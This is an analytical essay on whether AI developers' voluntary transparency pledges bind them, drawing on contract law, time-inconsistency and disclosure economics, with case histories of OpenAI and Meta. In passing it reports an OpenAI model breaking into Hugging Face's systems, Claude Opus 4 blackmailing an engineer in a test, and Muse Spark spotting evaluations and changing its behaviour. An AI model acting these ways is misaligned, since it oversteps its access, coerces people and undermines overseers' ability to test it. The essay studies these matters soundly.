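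OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force. In August 2026, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework the company was applying. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new edition among the posts from 7 October to 9 November.

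### Clauses that narrow the promise

OpenAI promised to release information about "major deployments" but did not define "major". It was more specific about which deployments it would test, including significant agents that only its own staff use, and it made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for unclear cases. So a model could be important enough to test, but OpenAI could still consider its deployment too minor to report on publicly. The label "experimental", which Google has put on some public releases, raises the same problem. Limiting the scope can be reasonable, since full reports on every small update would waste effort and bury the important ones. But a company could choose a scope that outsiders can check, such as every new model it sells to the public.

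Exceptions for secrecy apply even to models clearly within scope. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024 (2024)*, the signatories promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except insofar as openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called the promise limited for this reason.

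The words about disproportion may apply to both halves of the exception or only to commercial information. If they apply to both, a company has to weigh any added risk against the value of publishing. If they apply only to commercial information, even a very slight risk is enough to excuse silence. Little of the promise would then remain, because almost any informative account of a safeguard gives some help to people who want to get around it. It therefore makes better sense to apply the words to both halves. The word "insofar" also limits how much a company can withhold. It can leave out a dangerous paragraph, but not the harmless pages around it.

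OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company redact or summarise its results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Those two reasons are only examples, so the company could cite others. Still, a company that redacts a report has to publish the rest, so this exception would not excuse publishing nothing.

OpenAI has kept more discretion over disclosing incidents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice in November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company investigates any failure of its safeguards and discloses it if that is possible and appropriate. The word "appropriate" could let it withhold an incident because disclosure would be embarrassing as easily as because it would be dangerous. But any employee can propose an incident for publication, and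 the Safety Advisory Group decides when staff disagree, so managers can't keep an incident quiet by never raising the question.

Some promises require a company only to try. In 2023 the companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it would have outsiders test certain models "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. But it calls full safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks) only an "aspirational north star".

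A company commits to even less when it only forecasts what it will do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would "expect to further update" its framework before any model reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level. It put Astra at that level in September 2026, apparently before finishing the update. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had only said what it expected to do.

Firm wording doesn't help much if the standard is vague. OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy highly capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". A company's promise of "appropriate" information about its tests is similarly weak, since a single paragraph might qualify.

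### The case that a promise revocable at will is no promise

In contract law, an illusory promise is a statement that sounds like a promise but leaves the speaker free to do as they like. In *Strong v. Sheffield*, an 1895 New York case, Strong held a debt that he could collect whenever he wanted. The debtor's wife guaranteed it, and in return Strong said he would wait until he wanted his money. He waited about two years, but the court decided that she owed him nothing because he had never been bound to wait.

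The question in that case was whether Strong had given anything in exchange for the guarantee. A pledge on a company's website is usually not part of a bargain, so the doctrine does not determine whether the pledge has legal force. But the reasoning behind the doctrine applies to any promise, including a developer's pledge to publish test results that reserves a right to withdraw at will.

1. Anyone who promises to do something accepts an obligation to do it.
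2. Anyone who has an obligation to do something is not free to leave it undone merely because he prefers to.
3. A developer that may withdraw its pledge at will is free to leave its results unpublished merely because it prefers to, since it can always withdraw the pledge first.
4. So the developer has no obligation to publish its results.
5. So it has not promised to publish them.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is true of obligations that cannot be withdrawn from, but many ordinary obligations allow withdrawal. An employee who may resign at any time still has to come to work until he resigns. Defenders of revocable commitments can argue that a developer is likewise bound until it withdraws, and they have four main replies.

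#### The promise binds until its maker withdraws it

A developer that pledges to publish its results but may withdraw at will must still either publish them or withdraw the pledge before the release. The pledge works like a friend's promise to "collect you at six unless I ring before five." He may ring for any reason or none, but if he neither rings nor comes, he has wronged you, because he promised to do one or the other. He can't excuse himself by saying that he could have rung.

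This reply defeats the argument only if withdrawing requires the developer to do something others can see, and to do it in time. If a private decision by the chief executive were enough, every failure to publish would count as a withdrawal and the developer could never break its word, which would put it in Strong's position. The same would be true if it could change its policy in March and apply the change to a model it released in February.

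American courts have drawn a similar line when a company requires people to bring complaints to a private arbitrator and reserves a right to change the rules. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas held that the video chain's promise to arbitrate was illusory, because it could change its terms at any time and nothing stopped it from applying the changes to earlier disputes. The Texas Supreme Court had upheld an employer's arbitration scheme in *In re Halliburton* (2002), where the employer had to give notice of changes and could not apply them to disputes it already knew about.

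If a developer can withdraw a transparency pledge by a public post on the morning of a launch, the pledge only obliges it to publish either the promised results or the post. That is not much more than it would have to do if it had only described its current practice, since it should correct a description that has become untrue. Customers can't plan around such a pledge and have to check before each release that it still stands.

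#### A duty to give notice or reasons is itself binding

If a developer must announce changes 60 days ahead, the third premise is false for the next 60 days. Even if the developer decides today to stop publishing, it must still publish the results for any model it releases next month. This is a real promise to publish, but it covers only the next 60 days, a period that restarts each day until the developer gives notice.

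If the notice clause covers changes to itself, a company must give 60 days' notice before deleting it, so the company cannot avoid the notice period by deleting the clause first. Drafters should state expressly that the clause covers itself, because a company could otherwise claim that it protects only the rest of the policy.

A duty to give reasons after a change is also binding, but it does not prevent the change. OpenAI would break its 30-day rule if it materially changed its framework and never explained why. Outsiders can therefore count on an explanation, which may be awkward for the company to write, but not on continued publication.

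#### Good faith limits the right

In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a buyer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could get leases that satisfied him. The seller backed out and argued that the buyer had promised nothing, since he could always declare himself dissatisfied. California's Supreme Court rejected that argument because the buyer had to judge the leases honestly.

This reply works well for exceptions that require a judgment. A developer that reserves the right to withhold results when publication "would increase risk" can use that right only if it believes publication would do so. If it withholds results because they are embarrassing, it breaks its promise, though outsiders may never find out.

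The reply is less convincing where a company may change its policy "at any time", because the company then doesn't have to judge anything before making a change. A reader could still appeal to the purpose of the clause. In 2023 OpenAI explained that its living document "distills our latest learnings", which suggests revision as knowledge improves. Deleting a disclosure promise the night before an embarrassing launch would be a poor use of that right. That criticism seems fair, but an unconditional clause gives the company a strong answer, and anyone who wants such a limit should ask the company to write it down.

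#### Changing the policy in public has a cost

A company that expects journalists to report a withdrawal, or employees to object to it, has a reason to keep its pledge, perhaps a better one than some promises provide. But an airline that expects bad headlines if it charges for hand luggage has not promised to carry it free. The prospect of criticism therefore does not rebut the argument that a pledge with a right to withdraw is not a promise. It shows only that such a pledge may be useful even if the argument is right.

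The consequences of withdrawing a commitment also depend on whether people notice. A developer that rewrites one line of a long policy faces few consequences unless someone compares the two versions. OpenAI's competitor clause is better in this respect because OpenAI must publicly acknowledge using it.

The argument therefore works against a pledge that a company may end silently or retroactively. If the company must end the pledge publicly, the argument shows only that it has promised little, and a notice period means it has promised more. Strong's guarantor did not have to pay for a promise that Strong could drop whenever he liked. Her case suggests that officials who held off regulating because of revocable pledges do not owe the companies any further patience.

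### One pledge, five clauses

Suppose a developer writes, "We will publish the results of our dangerous-capability tests on the day we release each major model," and adds one of five clauses to this commitment. It has not announced any change to the commitment so far. Thirty days from now, it releases a model that everyone agrees is major and publishes no results.

| Added clause | What an outsider can rely on | For how long | If no results appear next month |
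|---|---|---|---|
| "We may change this policy at any time." | Results, unless the company changes the policy first | Until it does, which could be tomorrow | Breach if the policy still stood at release; withdrawal if the company had announced a change |
| "We will announce any change, with reasons, 60 days before it takes effect." | Results throughout the notice period, and reasons for any change | At least the next 60 days | Breach, even if the company announces a change today |
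| "This pledge ends when a law requires similar reports." | Results until the law takes effect | Until a date that legislators choose | Breach before that date; neither afterwards, because the pledge has expired |
| "We may end this pledge if a leading rival releases a comparable model without results." | Results while rivals publish theirs | Until a rival stops | Breach if no rival has stopped; withdrawal if one has and the company announces that it is ending the pledge |
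| "We may withhold results whose publication would increase risk." | All the results that are safe to publish | Indefinitely | Neither if every result was dangerous; otherwise breach |

The company might also use the clause "at any time" to edit the page quietly the night before the release. That would be a lapse, but the company could say it had reserved this right, since the clause does not mention an announcement. Adding the words "by public notice" would remove that defence and would barely burden an honest company.

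A hospital choosing a model for the spring can plan around the notice clause. The competitor clause is much less useful, because the hospital would have to follow the conduct of every leading developer, and the weakest of them could end the pledge for every customer. The risk exception seems more generous because it never expires, but the hospital can't tell honest use from abuse unless someone independent sees the withheld results. The company could make abuse easier to detect by promising to publish at least the list of tests it ran and the general reason for each omission.

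Real policies combine these clauses. OpenAI's promise in the Preparedness Framework to publish information about its tests applies to "major" deployments, allows redaction and is in a document that the company may revise without notice. If OpenAI released a major model and published nothing about its tests while the promise was in force, that would be a breach. If it had announced beforehand that it was removing the promise, that would be a withdrawal. If it could show that the deployment was not major, it would be neither. A critic who wants to prove a breach therefore needs a dated copy of the policy in force on the day of the release.

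## Why a sincere commitment may still be dropped

A company that withdraws a disclosure promise, such as a promise to publish its test results, may have made it sincerely. An unforeseen event, such as a lawsuit or the arrival of a strong rival, may have changed its leaders' minds. But economists have shown that a sincere promise can become unattractive to keep even when everything goes as its maker expected.

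### How the best plan stops being the best plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government would like nobody to build houses there, so its best plan is to announce that it will never pay for flood protection. But once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders can foresee this, so they build there unless the law forbids it, and the army's engineers later add dams to protect the houses.

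Patents raise the same problem. A government encourages people to invent by promising them a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could make it. Hardly anyone thinks the government should cancel patents for this reason, because it's clear that people would then invent less.

Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it was the best option when its maker chose it, but the maker will later do better by abandoning it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

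Suppose a developer promises in January to publish the results of its dangerous-capability tests. It hopes the promise will help persuade a hospital to sign a three-year contract and legislators to drop a bill that would require publication. By June the hospital has signed and the legislature has adjourned without passing the bill. The developer has received most of what it wanted from the promise, but it still has to pay people to write up the results. It would now rather not keep the promise, even though it would make the same one again if it were back in January.

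Kydland and Prescott show why this happens with a two-period model. In the first period, people act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the second period arrives, the government treats those actions as fixed and chooses whatever is best from there. It therefore ignores how people's expectations of that choice affected what they did earlier. The later choice matches the original plan only if those expectations did not affect what people did, or if what they did had no effect on how well things turned out. An AI developer that makes a public promise usually hopes that the promise will affect what people do, and that their actions will affect how well things turn out.

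A company that breaks a promise may have been sincere and far-sighted when making it, though critics often infer the opposite. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step and still departs from its earlier plan. The problem also doesn't require a government at odds with its citizens. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasised that it arises even when all households have identical tastes.

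The maker of the promise suffers too, because people learn to expect it to be broken. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government can reduce unemployment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people come to expect the faster rise, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than if the government had been forced to keep prices stable. Customers who expect developers to drop inconvenient promises will likewise discount those promises from the start. A developer that sincerely wants their trust would then be better off if it couldn't break its promises.

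In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) had already studied how people give up that freedom on purpose. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he merely says he will go no higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price plus the forfeit would exceed what the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet may as well accept his offer.

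Schelling saw a weakness in a buyer's bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a set price. The seller could find the third party and offer them a modest sum to release the buyer, so the bet works best if the third party is hard to reach. A developer's promise is similarly weak if its own board can waive it, because the developer can easily reach its board.

People without a third party can pledge their reputations instead. According to Schelling, this works only if others know both what the person said he would do and what he did, so it fails if the outcome is secret or unobservable. He was writing about winning better terms from an opponent, but the same condition applies to a developer that wants the public to believe it.

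### A model of a promise to disclose

The hospital's contract will come up for renewal and the legislators will return, so a developer that breaks its promise in June may face consequences later. A simple model can illustrate when that prospect is enough to make the developer keep its promise, though the model's numbers do not describe any real company.

Suppose customers' trust is worth v to a developer each year, and disclosure costs it c each year. The developer values money next year at a fraction d of money today, so if d is 0.9, 10 next year is worth 9 to it now. If customers notice that the developer has stopped disclosing, they permanently stop trusting it from the following year.

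If the developer keeps its promise for ever, it gains v − c every year, which is worth (v − c)/(1 − d) today. If it stops now and customers always notice, it gets v this year, because they trusted it when the year began, and nothing afterwards. It therefore does better by keeping the promise if

(v − c)/(1 − d) ≥ v, which simplifies to c ≤ d·v.

With v = 10 and d = 0.9, the developer keeps the promise as long as disclosure costs no more than 9. At a cost of 8, keeping it is worth 20 and stopping is worth 10. At a cost of 9.5, keeping it is worth only 5, less than the 10 from stopping, so the developer stops, even though a promise it could not break would have earned it 0.5 a year. Time inconsistency therefore arises again at any cost between 9 and 10, because the developer would sincerely like to bind itself but would later like to get out.

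A less patient company drops its commitment sooner. If d is 0.5, the limit falls from 9 to 5. A developer might be impatient because it is running out of money, its executives expect to leave soon, or they believe the next model will determine which company survives.

The developer could also stop quietly and hope that nobody notices. If customers notice with probability q each year, stopping is worth v/(1 − d + d·q), because the developer continues to enjoy their trust until they find out. The promise then survives only if

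c ≤ v·d·q/(1 − d + d·q).

The table gives this limit for v = 10.

| Chance per year that customers notice | Highest cost at which a patient developer (d = 0.9) keeps its promise | Highest cost for an impatient one (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 5 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 3.1 | 0.5 |

People quickly notice when a flagship model has no system card, but they are much less likely to notice that a card leaves out two tests included in the previous one, or that the testers had less time. If this account is right, companies will keep publishing documents with familiar names after they stop including everything they promised.

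Outsiders may also fail to notice a lapse because they knew so little to begin with. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained in 2024 that outsiders did not know the results of companies' adversarial testing, or even exactly what the companies were testing for.

Customers sometimes forgive a lapse, which the model doesn't allow for. If they trusted the developer again after two years, the limit for a patient developer whose lapses are always noticed would fall from 9 to about 6.3. The model also assumes that a company considers only profit, but people who believe they owe the public what they promised may keep a promise at a loss, at least for a while.

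### The theory that companies disclose without promising

Some economists would say that the model overstates the importance of promises. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost will do so unprompted, because buyers will otherwise assume the worst. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this argument, known as the unraveling result. If it held for AI safety, suspicious customers would force developers to publish even after they had dropped their disclosure commitments.

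Imagine three developers whose models have safety scores of 9, 6 and 3. Customers know the three scores but not which developer has which. They pay each developer according to the score they expect its model to have.

If all three stay silent, customers value each at the average, 6. The best developer can get 9 by publishing its score, so it publishes. Customers then know that a silent developer has either 6 or 3, and value it at 4.5. The middle developer can get 6 by publishing, so it publishes too. The worst developer then gains nothing by staying silent, because customers can work out that its score is 3.

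Now suppose publishing costs 2. The best developer still publishes, because it keeps 7, compared with 6 if all three stayed silent. The middle one stays silent, because it would keep only 4 by publishing but gets 4.5 if it and the worst both stay silent. Customers can then no longer tell a fairly safe model from a poor one.

That outcome depends partly on what customers assume about silent developers. If they already assumed every silent developer was a 3, the middle developer would prefer to pay to disclose and keep 4. Both outcomes are stable. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that such models can have several equilibria, and propose selecting the one in which the market values silent developers most highly. Here, the middle developer stays silent in that equilibrium.

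In one model, only the company knows exactly what disclosure would cost it. When it stays silent, investors can't tell whether it has bad news or an unusually high cost, so they judge it less harshly than they otherwise would. Much the same happens when an AI developer withholds the results of a biology test and cites security. Customers can't tell whether it is protecting the public or hiding a bad score, so they will probably assume something in between.

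Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the original result. All of them are doubtful for information about AI safety.

- Quality runs along a single scale. An AI model may refuse to help with weapons but give dangerous medical advice. A high score on a hacking test is also a warning to a regulator and an advertisement to a security firm.
- Sellers know their own quality. Developers often don't know how safe their models are. A company can also claim that it never ran a particular test, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.
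- Disclosure is free. Developers have to pay for it in staff time, and may also give away secrets or attract lawsuits.
- Sellers do not respond strategically to one another. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they watch one another closely. In some economic models of a market with two sellers, both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed buyers would make them compete harder on price.
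- Buyers will pay something for any improvement. A firm that wants help with its accounts gains little if the model also refuses to help someone design a pathogen. Most of the people who would be harmed are not customers.
- Buyers all want the same thing. A bank may care about data leaks and a school about what the model tells children.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Many have never heard of a system card and would not miss it.
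- Buyers know the range of quality on offer. Customers in the example knew that one model scored 3, but nobody knows how unsafe the worst frontier model is.

Dranove and Jin give cigarettes as an example for the last assumption. A company with a slightly less harmful cigarette could have advertised the fact, but that would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes were harmful. A developer that published a frightening test result might similarly persuade customers that its rivals' models were just as bad, which would hurt the whole industry.

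Experiments give some support to the doubt about buyers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information and a receiver had to act on what he knew. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders guessed fairly accurately how receivers would act. A business that tries a new model every month may get enough feedback to learn to distrust silence. But feedback about catastrophic risks is rare, and nobody would want to learn by going through a catastrophe.

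The theory also assumes that buyers can verify what they read and that sellers don't disclose selectively. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how people choose AI systems when sellers know more than buyers do, points out that developers can choose what to include in voluntary model cards and which benchmark results to publish. A developer that publishes nine good scores and leaves out the tenth doesn't appear to be withholding anything.

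The theory still explains rather well why hospitals with high rankings advertise them while average hospitals keep quiet. It probably also explains much of what AI developers publish about performance, where customers compare products directly and notice when a number is missing. It is weakest for the disclosures that safety researchers most want, which are the ones where a promise might make a difference.

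### What makes a promise harder to keep

A developer that publishes in detail may teach its rivals something. In March 2023 OpenAI left the size, training data and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report, and gave "the competitive landscape" as one of its two reasons. OpenAI had not promised to reveal these details, but worry about competition can also undermine a promise. That worry is a fairly convincing reason to keep a training method secret, but a less convincing one to withhold the results of a weapons test. Knowing that a rival's model did badly does not help an engineer build a better one, though a detailed account of how the rival fixed the problem might.

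Rivals can also make a company regret its promise without learning anything. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. He is writing about safety practices in general, and the description fits disclosure only under certain conditions. If customers reward the developer that publishes, it does better by publishing whatever the others do, and there is no dilemma. But if most of the benefit is public trust in AI as a whole, a silent developer gets its share of the trust without paying for it. (Anthropic also cited competition when it weakened its policy in February 2026, mainly in connection with pausing development.)

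OpenAI's other reason for saying so little about GPT-4 was safety. Publication can help people misuse a model, especially if it describes how to get round a safeguard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about estimating AI risks, acknowledges this danger, but the workshop's participants still favoured sharing general findings widely and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.

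A company that cites security for withholding a passage from the public is probably sincere if it shows the passage to a government institute or an outside evaluator. If nobody outside the company sees the passage, the company could equally well be hiding something embarrassing. A sincere security reason may also stop applying. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use, and it released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

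Legal exposure can lead a company to drop a transparency commitment. Developers seldom mention this cause, perhaps because admitting that a document might help people sue would show them where to look for evidence. A precise account of training data could help authors prove that a company copied their books, and a published test result could help an injured person prove that the company knew about a danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that without legal protection companies may have strong reasons to suppress information. Its participants suggested safe harbours, which are rules that shield a company from some of the consequences of reporting a problem.

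However, the threat of lawsuits can also discourage silence, because investors can sue a company for hiding bad news. *No news is good news*, a theoretical study of corporate disclosure, finds that this risk may make investors less sceptical when a company says nothing. They can reason that a company with very bad news would have disclosed it for fear of being sued. That reasoning would reassure an AI developer's customers only if they believed the company faced a real risk of being caught and sued.

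The time it takes to write a report matters most in the last week before a release. OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week, according to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, and a whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. A team with one week for tests has little time to explain them to the public. An executive can promise a careful report without foreseeing that, months later, it may be the only thing delaying a launch when a rival is expected to announce a model within days.

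Companies are more likely to say that a model didn't need a report than to admit that they ran out of time to write one. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, it said the model was "not a frontier model". That explanation may be honest, but a company in a hurry would want it to be true, and the company decides what counts as a frontier model.

Promises to publish test results can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical finding that sellers may collect less information about their products if the law makes them disclose it. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects, for example. A developer bound by its own promise has a similar reason not to run a test that could go badly. Dranove and Jin also report a finding that may explain why some developers avoid making such promises. A seller with good results may keep quiet because publishing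 them would lead buyers to expect the next results too, and those could be worse.

New leaders may not feel bound by a promise they did not make. The obligation belongs to the company and survives a change of chief executive, but the person who announced it would be much more embarrassed to break it than a successor would. Kydland and Prescott argued that the difficulty arises because future policymakers have no incentive to honour expectations that helped their predecessors. A new owner may have even less reason to keep the promise, particularly if it paid a high price and wants quick results. Where the chief executive decides on policy changes, as at OpenAI, a single appointment could matter a great deal. Companies are unlikely to admit that a new chief executive cares less about transparency than the last one did.

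A change of government can remove the officials who would have complained about a broken commitment. The companies made the 2023 commitments to the Biden administration, which left office in January 2025, and its successor had no stake in enforcing them. Officials may also begin to treat caution as a handicap in a race with other countries. In 2025, Google gave up its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and, according to Wildeford, cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. That pledge was about conduct, but a developer could give the same reasons for no longer publishing its results. Elections can also bring in a government that takes more interest in the commitments, which would give companies a reason to keep them.

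### What makes a promise easier to keep

Wildeford argued in early 2025 that companies could leave voluntary commitments whenever they liked, with few or no immediate repercussions. He also thought the commitments had some force, because companies know that officials and the public are watching. These views are compatible because, in the model, this scrutiny makes a lapse more likely to be noticed and the consequences for the company worse, but only while officials and the public stay interested.

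Employees are best placed to notice when a company drops a commitment. They know whether it ran a test that is missing from the system card, while outsiders can only guess. They can also hurt a company by leaving, since a few hundred researchers are hard to replace. But at Google, employees seem to have had more power to obtain a pledge about weapons than to preserve it. The company made the pledge in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract. It later dismissed employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and then dropped the pledge.

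Business customers can demand a system card before they sign a contract and again at renewal. A large bank that needs test results for its own risk managers is worth more to a developer than thousands of users who have never heard of such results. This pressure weakens when customers have no other supplier. Dranove and Jin note that a high-quality seller already at capacity gains little from disclosure, and some teaching hospitals have shown little interest in report cards for this reason. A developer with more customers than its computers can serve is in a similar position.

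Even without enforcing a promise, regulators can give companies a reason to keep it by making clear that they will propose a law if companies abandon it. Courts may also help. Wildeford points out that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers publish careful safety tests, one that stops testing may find it harder to convince a judge that it took reasonable care. The argument is weaker for publication than for testing, because a company could test a model carefully without publishing the results, and an injured person would then have to show that the failure to publish caused the injury.

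Some disclosure benefits the company that makes it. In 1894 American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical devices for a fee and reported on their safety. Makers of good devices paid for the tests because the reports distinguished them from makers of bad ones. AI developers have similar reasons to publish system cards that help them sell to cautious businesses and recruit researchers. In the model, c is then zero or negative, and the company would publish even if it had never promised to.

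A company can benefit even from disclosing bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of the earnings forecasts that managers chose to publish were disappointing, which simpler theories of disclosure rule out. Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 blackmailing an engineer in a test may have worried some customers, but it also showed that the company looked for such behaviour and was willing to describe it. But a developer gets less credit for reporting a fault that it has not managed to fix.

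Companies also gain less from this kind of disclosure as they become established. Dranove and Jin observe that good reviews especially help sellers without a strong brand, such as Japanese carmakers when they entered the American market in the 1970s. A young AI company might publish everything because nobody has a reason to trust it yet. Ten years later, customers may trust it enough already, and the same publications would bring in less new business. But it would also have a larger reputation to lose if it were caught breaking a promise, which gives it some reason to keep the commitment.

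## What became of particular transparency promises

OpenAI published freely in its early years, when it was still building a reputation. It has since dropped some disclosures and added others, as have several of its rivals. When critics accuse these companies of breaking a promise, the original wording often committed them to less than people remember.

### OpenAI and the publication of research

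In December 2015 OpenAI was a new non-profit with $1 billion in pledged donations and no products. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code" and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world".

The sentence about patents is a commitment, but the one about papers commits OpenAI only to encouraging its staff to publish, so the company could keep it even in a year when nobody published anything. Critics who say that OpenAI promised to publish its research overstate what it wrote. Their mistake is understandable given the organisation's name, and OpenAI did not warn in the announcement that the encouragement might fade.

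The founders already had that in mind. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Elon Musk in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was right for the short and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI released the email in 2024, after Musk sued over its founding statements. OpenAI did go on to publish a great deal, so the email doesn't show that the announcement was insincere. But a researcher who joined because of the announcement would surely have liked to know that the research director expected the policy to end.

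For some years OpenAI did more than it had promised. When it had 60 researchers and engineers, a statement of its mission described its practice at the time: "We publish at top machine learning conferences". Although OpenAI itself decided what to publish, its 2018 Charter forecast that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

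The forecast came true most visibly in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has a long system card and pages of exam results, including a score around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. But OpenAI withheld other details, even the hardware and computing power used in training. One graph shows how closely OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It gives each model's computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can check the prediction but can't work out how much computing power GPT-4 took.

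OpenAI published less, as it had forecast, but the first reason it gave was competition, which it hadn't mentioned in the forecast. In an interview that week, Sutskever said bluntly that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly.

OpenAI also wrote in the report, "We plan to make further technical details available to additional third parties", so that they could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Few people seem to have followed up on this plan. OpenAI does not appear to have told the public whom it consulted or what they advised, so outsiders can't tell whether it carried out the plan.

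OpenAI's newest statement on the subject is *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026. None of its five principles concerns publishing research, but Altman did promise that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". This promise is useful if OpenAI keeps it, and the post itself was arguably the first test. Altman explained in general terms that OpenAI has to update its positions as it learns, and that it now has much more influence than it did a few years ago. But he did not mention the Charter or list what had changed since 2018, so Euronews (2026) had to compare the two texts to find the differences.

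It isn't clear whether the new principles replace the Charter. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, including the sentence that "today" it publishes most of its AI research. A reader who didn't know the Charter's age could think this describes the company now. OpenAI still publishes some research, along with its system cards and Model Spec, but it keeps even the size of its flagship models secret. It ought to correct the sentence or add a date to it.

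It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has kept its founders' promise to share patents with the world. In 2024 it pledged to use its patents only defensively, which means roughly that it won't sue people for infringement unless they act against it or its users. That may be what the founders meant by sharing, or it may fall well short of it.

### Meta and open weights

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known public case for open weights in July 2024, when Meta released its Llama 3.1 models. "Meta is committed to open source AI", he wrote. Meta calls its models open source although it does not release their training data. Zuckerberg did not say which models this commitment covered or how long it would last, so on a strict reading Meta could have met it by releasing one small model a year.

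Most of Zuckerberg's essay explained why Meta released its models' weights. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it didn't want to depend on a rival's technology as it depended on Apple's phones. He gave these reasons partly to persuade developers that Llama would be around for the long term. The explanation was probably honest, but it gave developers a reason to expect future releases more than a right to them. A few months earlier, he had told an interviewer that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that release would be irresponsible.

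He repeated that qualification more prominently a year later in Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a shift that might lead Meta to scale back its releases. Meta replied to such reports that its position had not changed and that it had never released everything it developed. Meta had a point about its past conduct, but it had publicly weakened its commitment by going from promising openness to stressing that it would be careful about what it released.

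In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, and did not release its weights. The company made the model available in its own app and website and gave selected users a private preview of the version for software developers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sell. Meta said it hoped to open future versions, but that gave developers who had built businesses on Llama very little to act on.

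Yet Meta disclosed a good deal about Muse Spark. It published a safety report with test results from before and after it added safeguards. It also reported an awkward finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which had never seen a model recognise so often that it was being tested. Meta's own follow-up found initial evidence that this recognition changed the model's behaviour in a small share of alignment tests, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities, and Meta decided that the finding was no reason to delay the launch. Someone with the weights could have looked for this behaviour, but might have taken months to find it. Because Meta was less open with the weights than it had been with Llama's but quite forthcoming about its test results, a single verdict on its "openness" is rather unhelpful.

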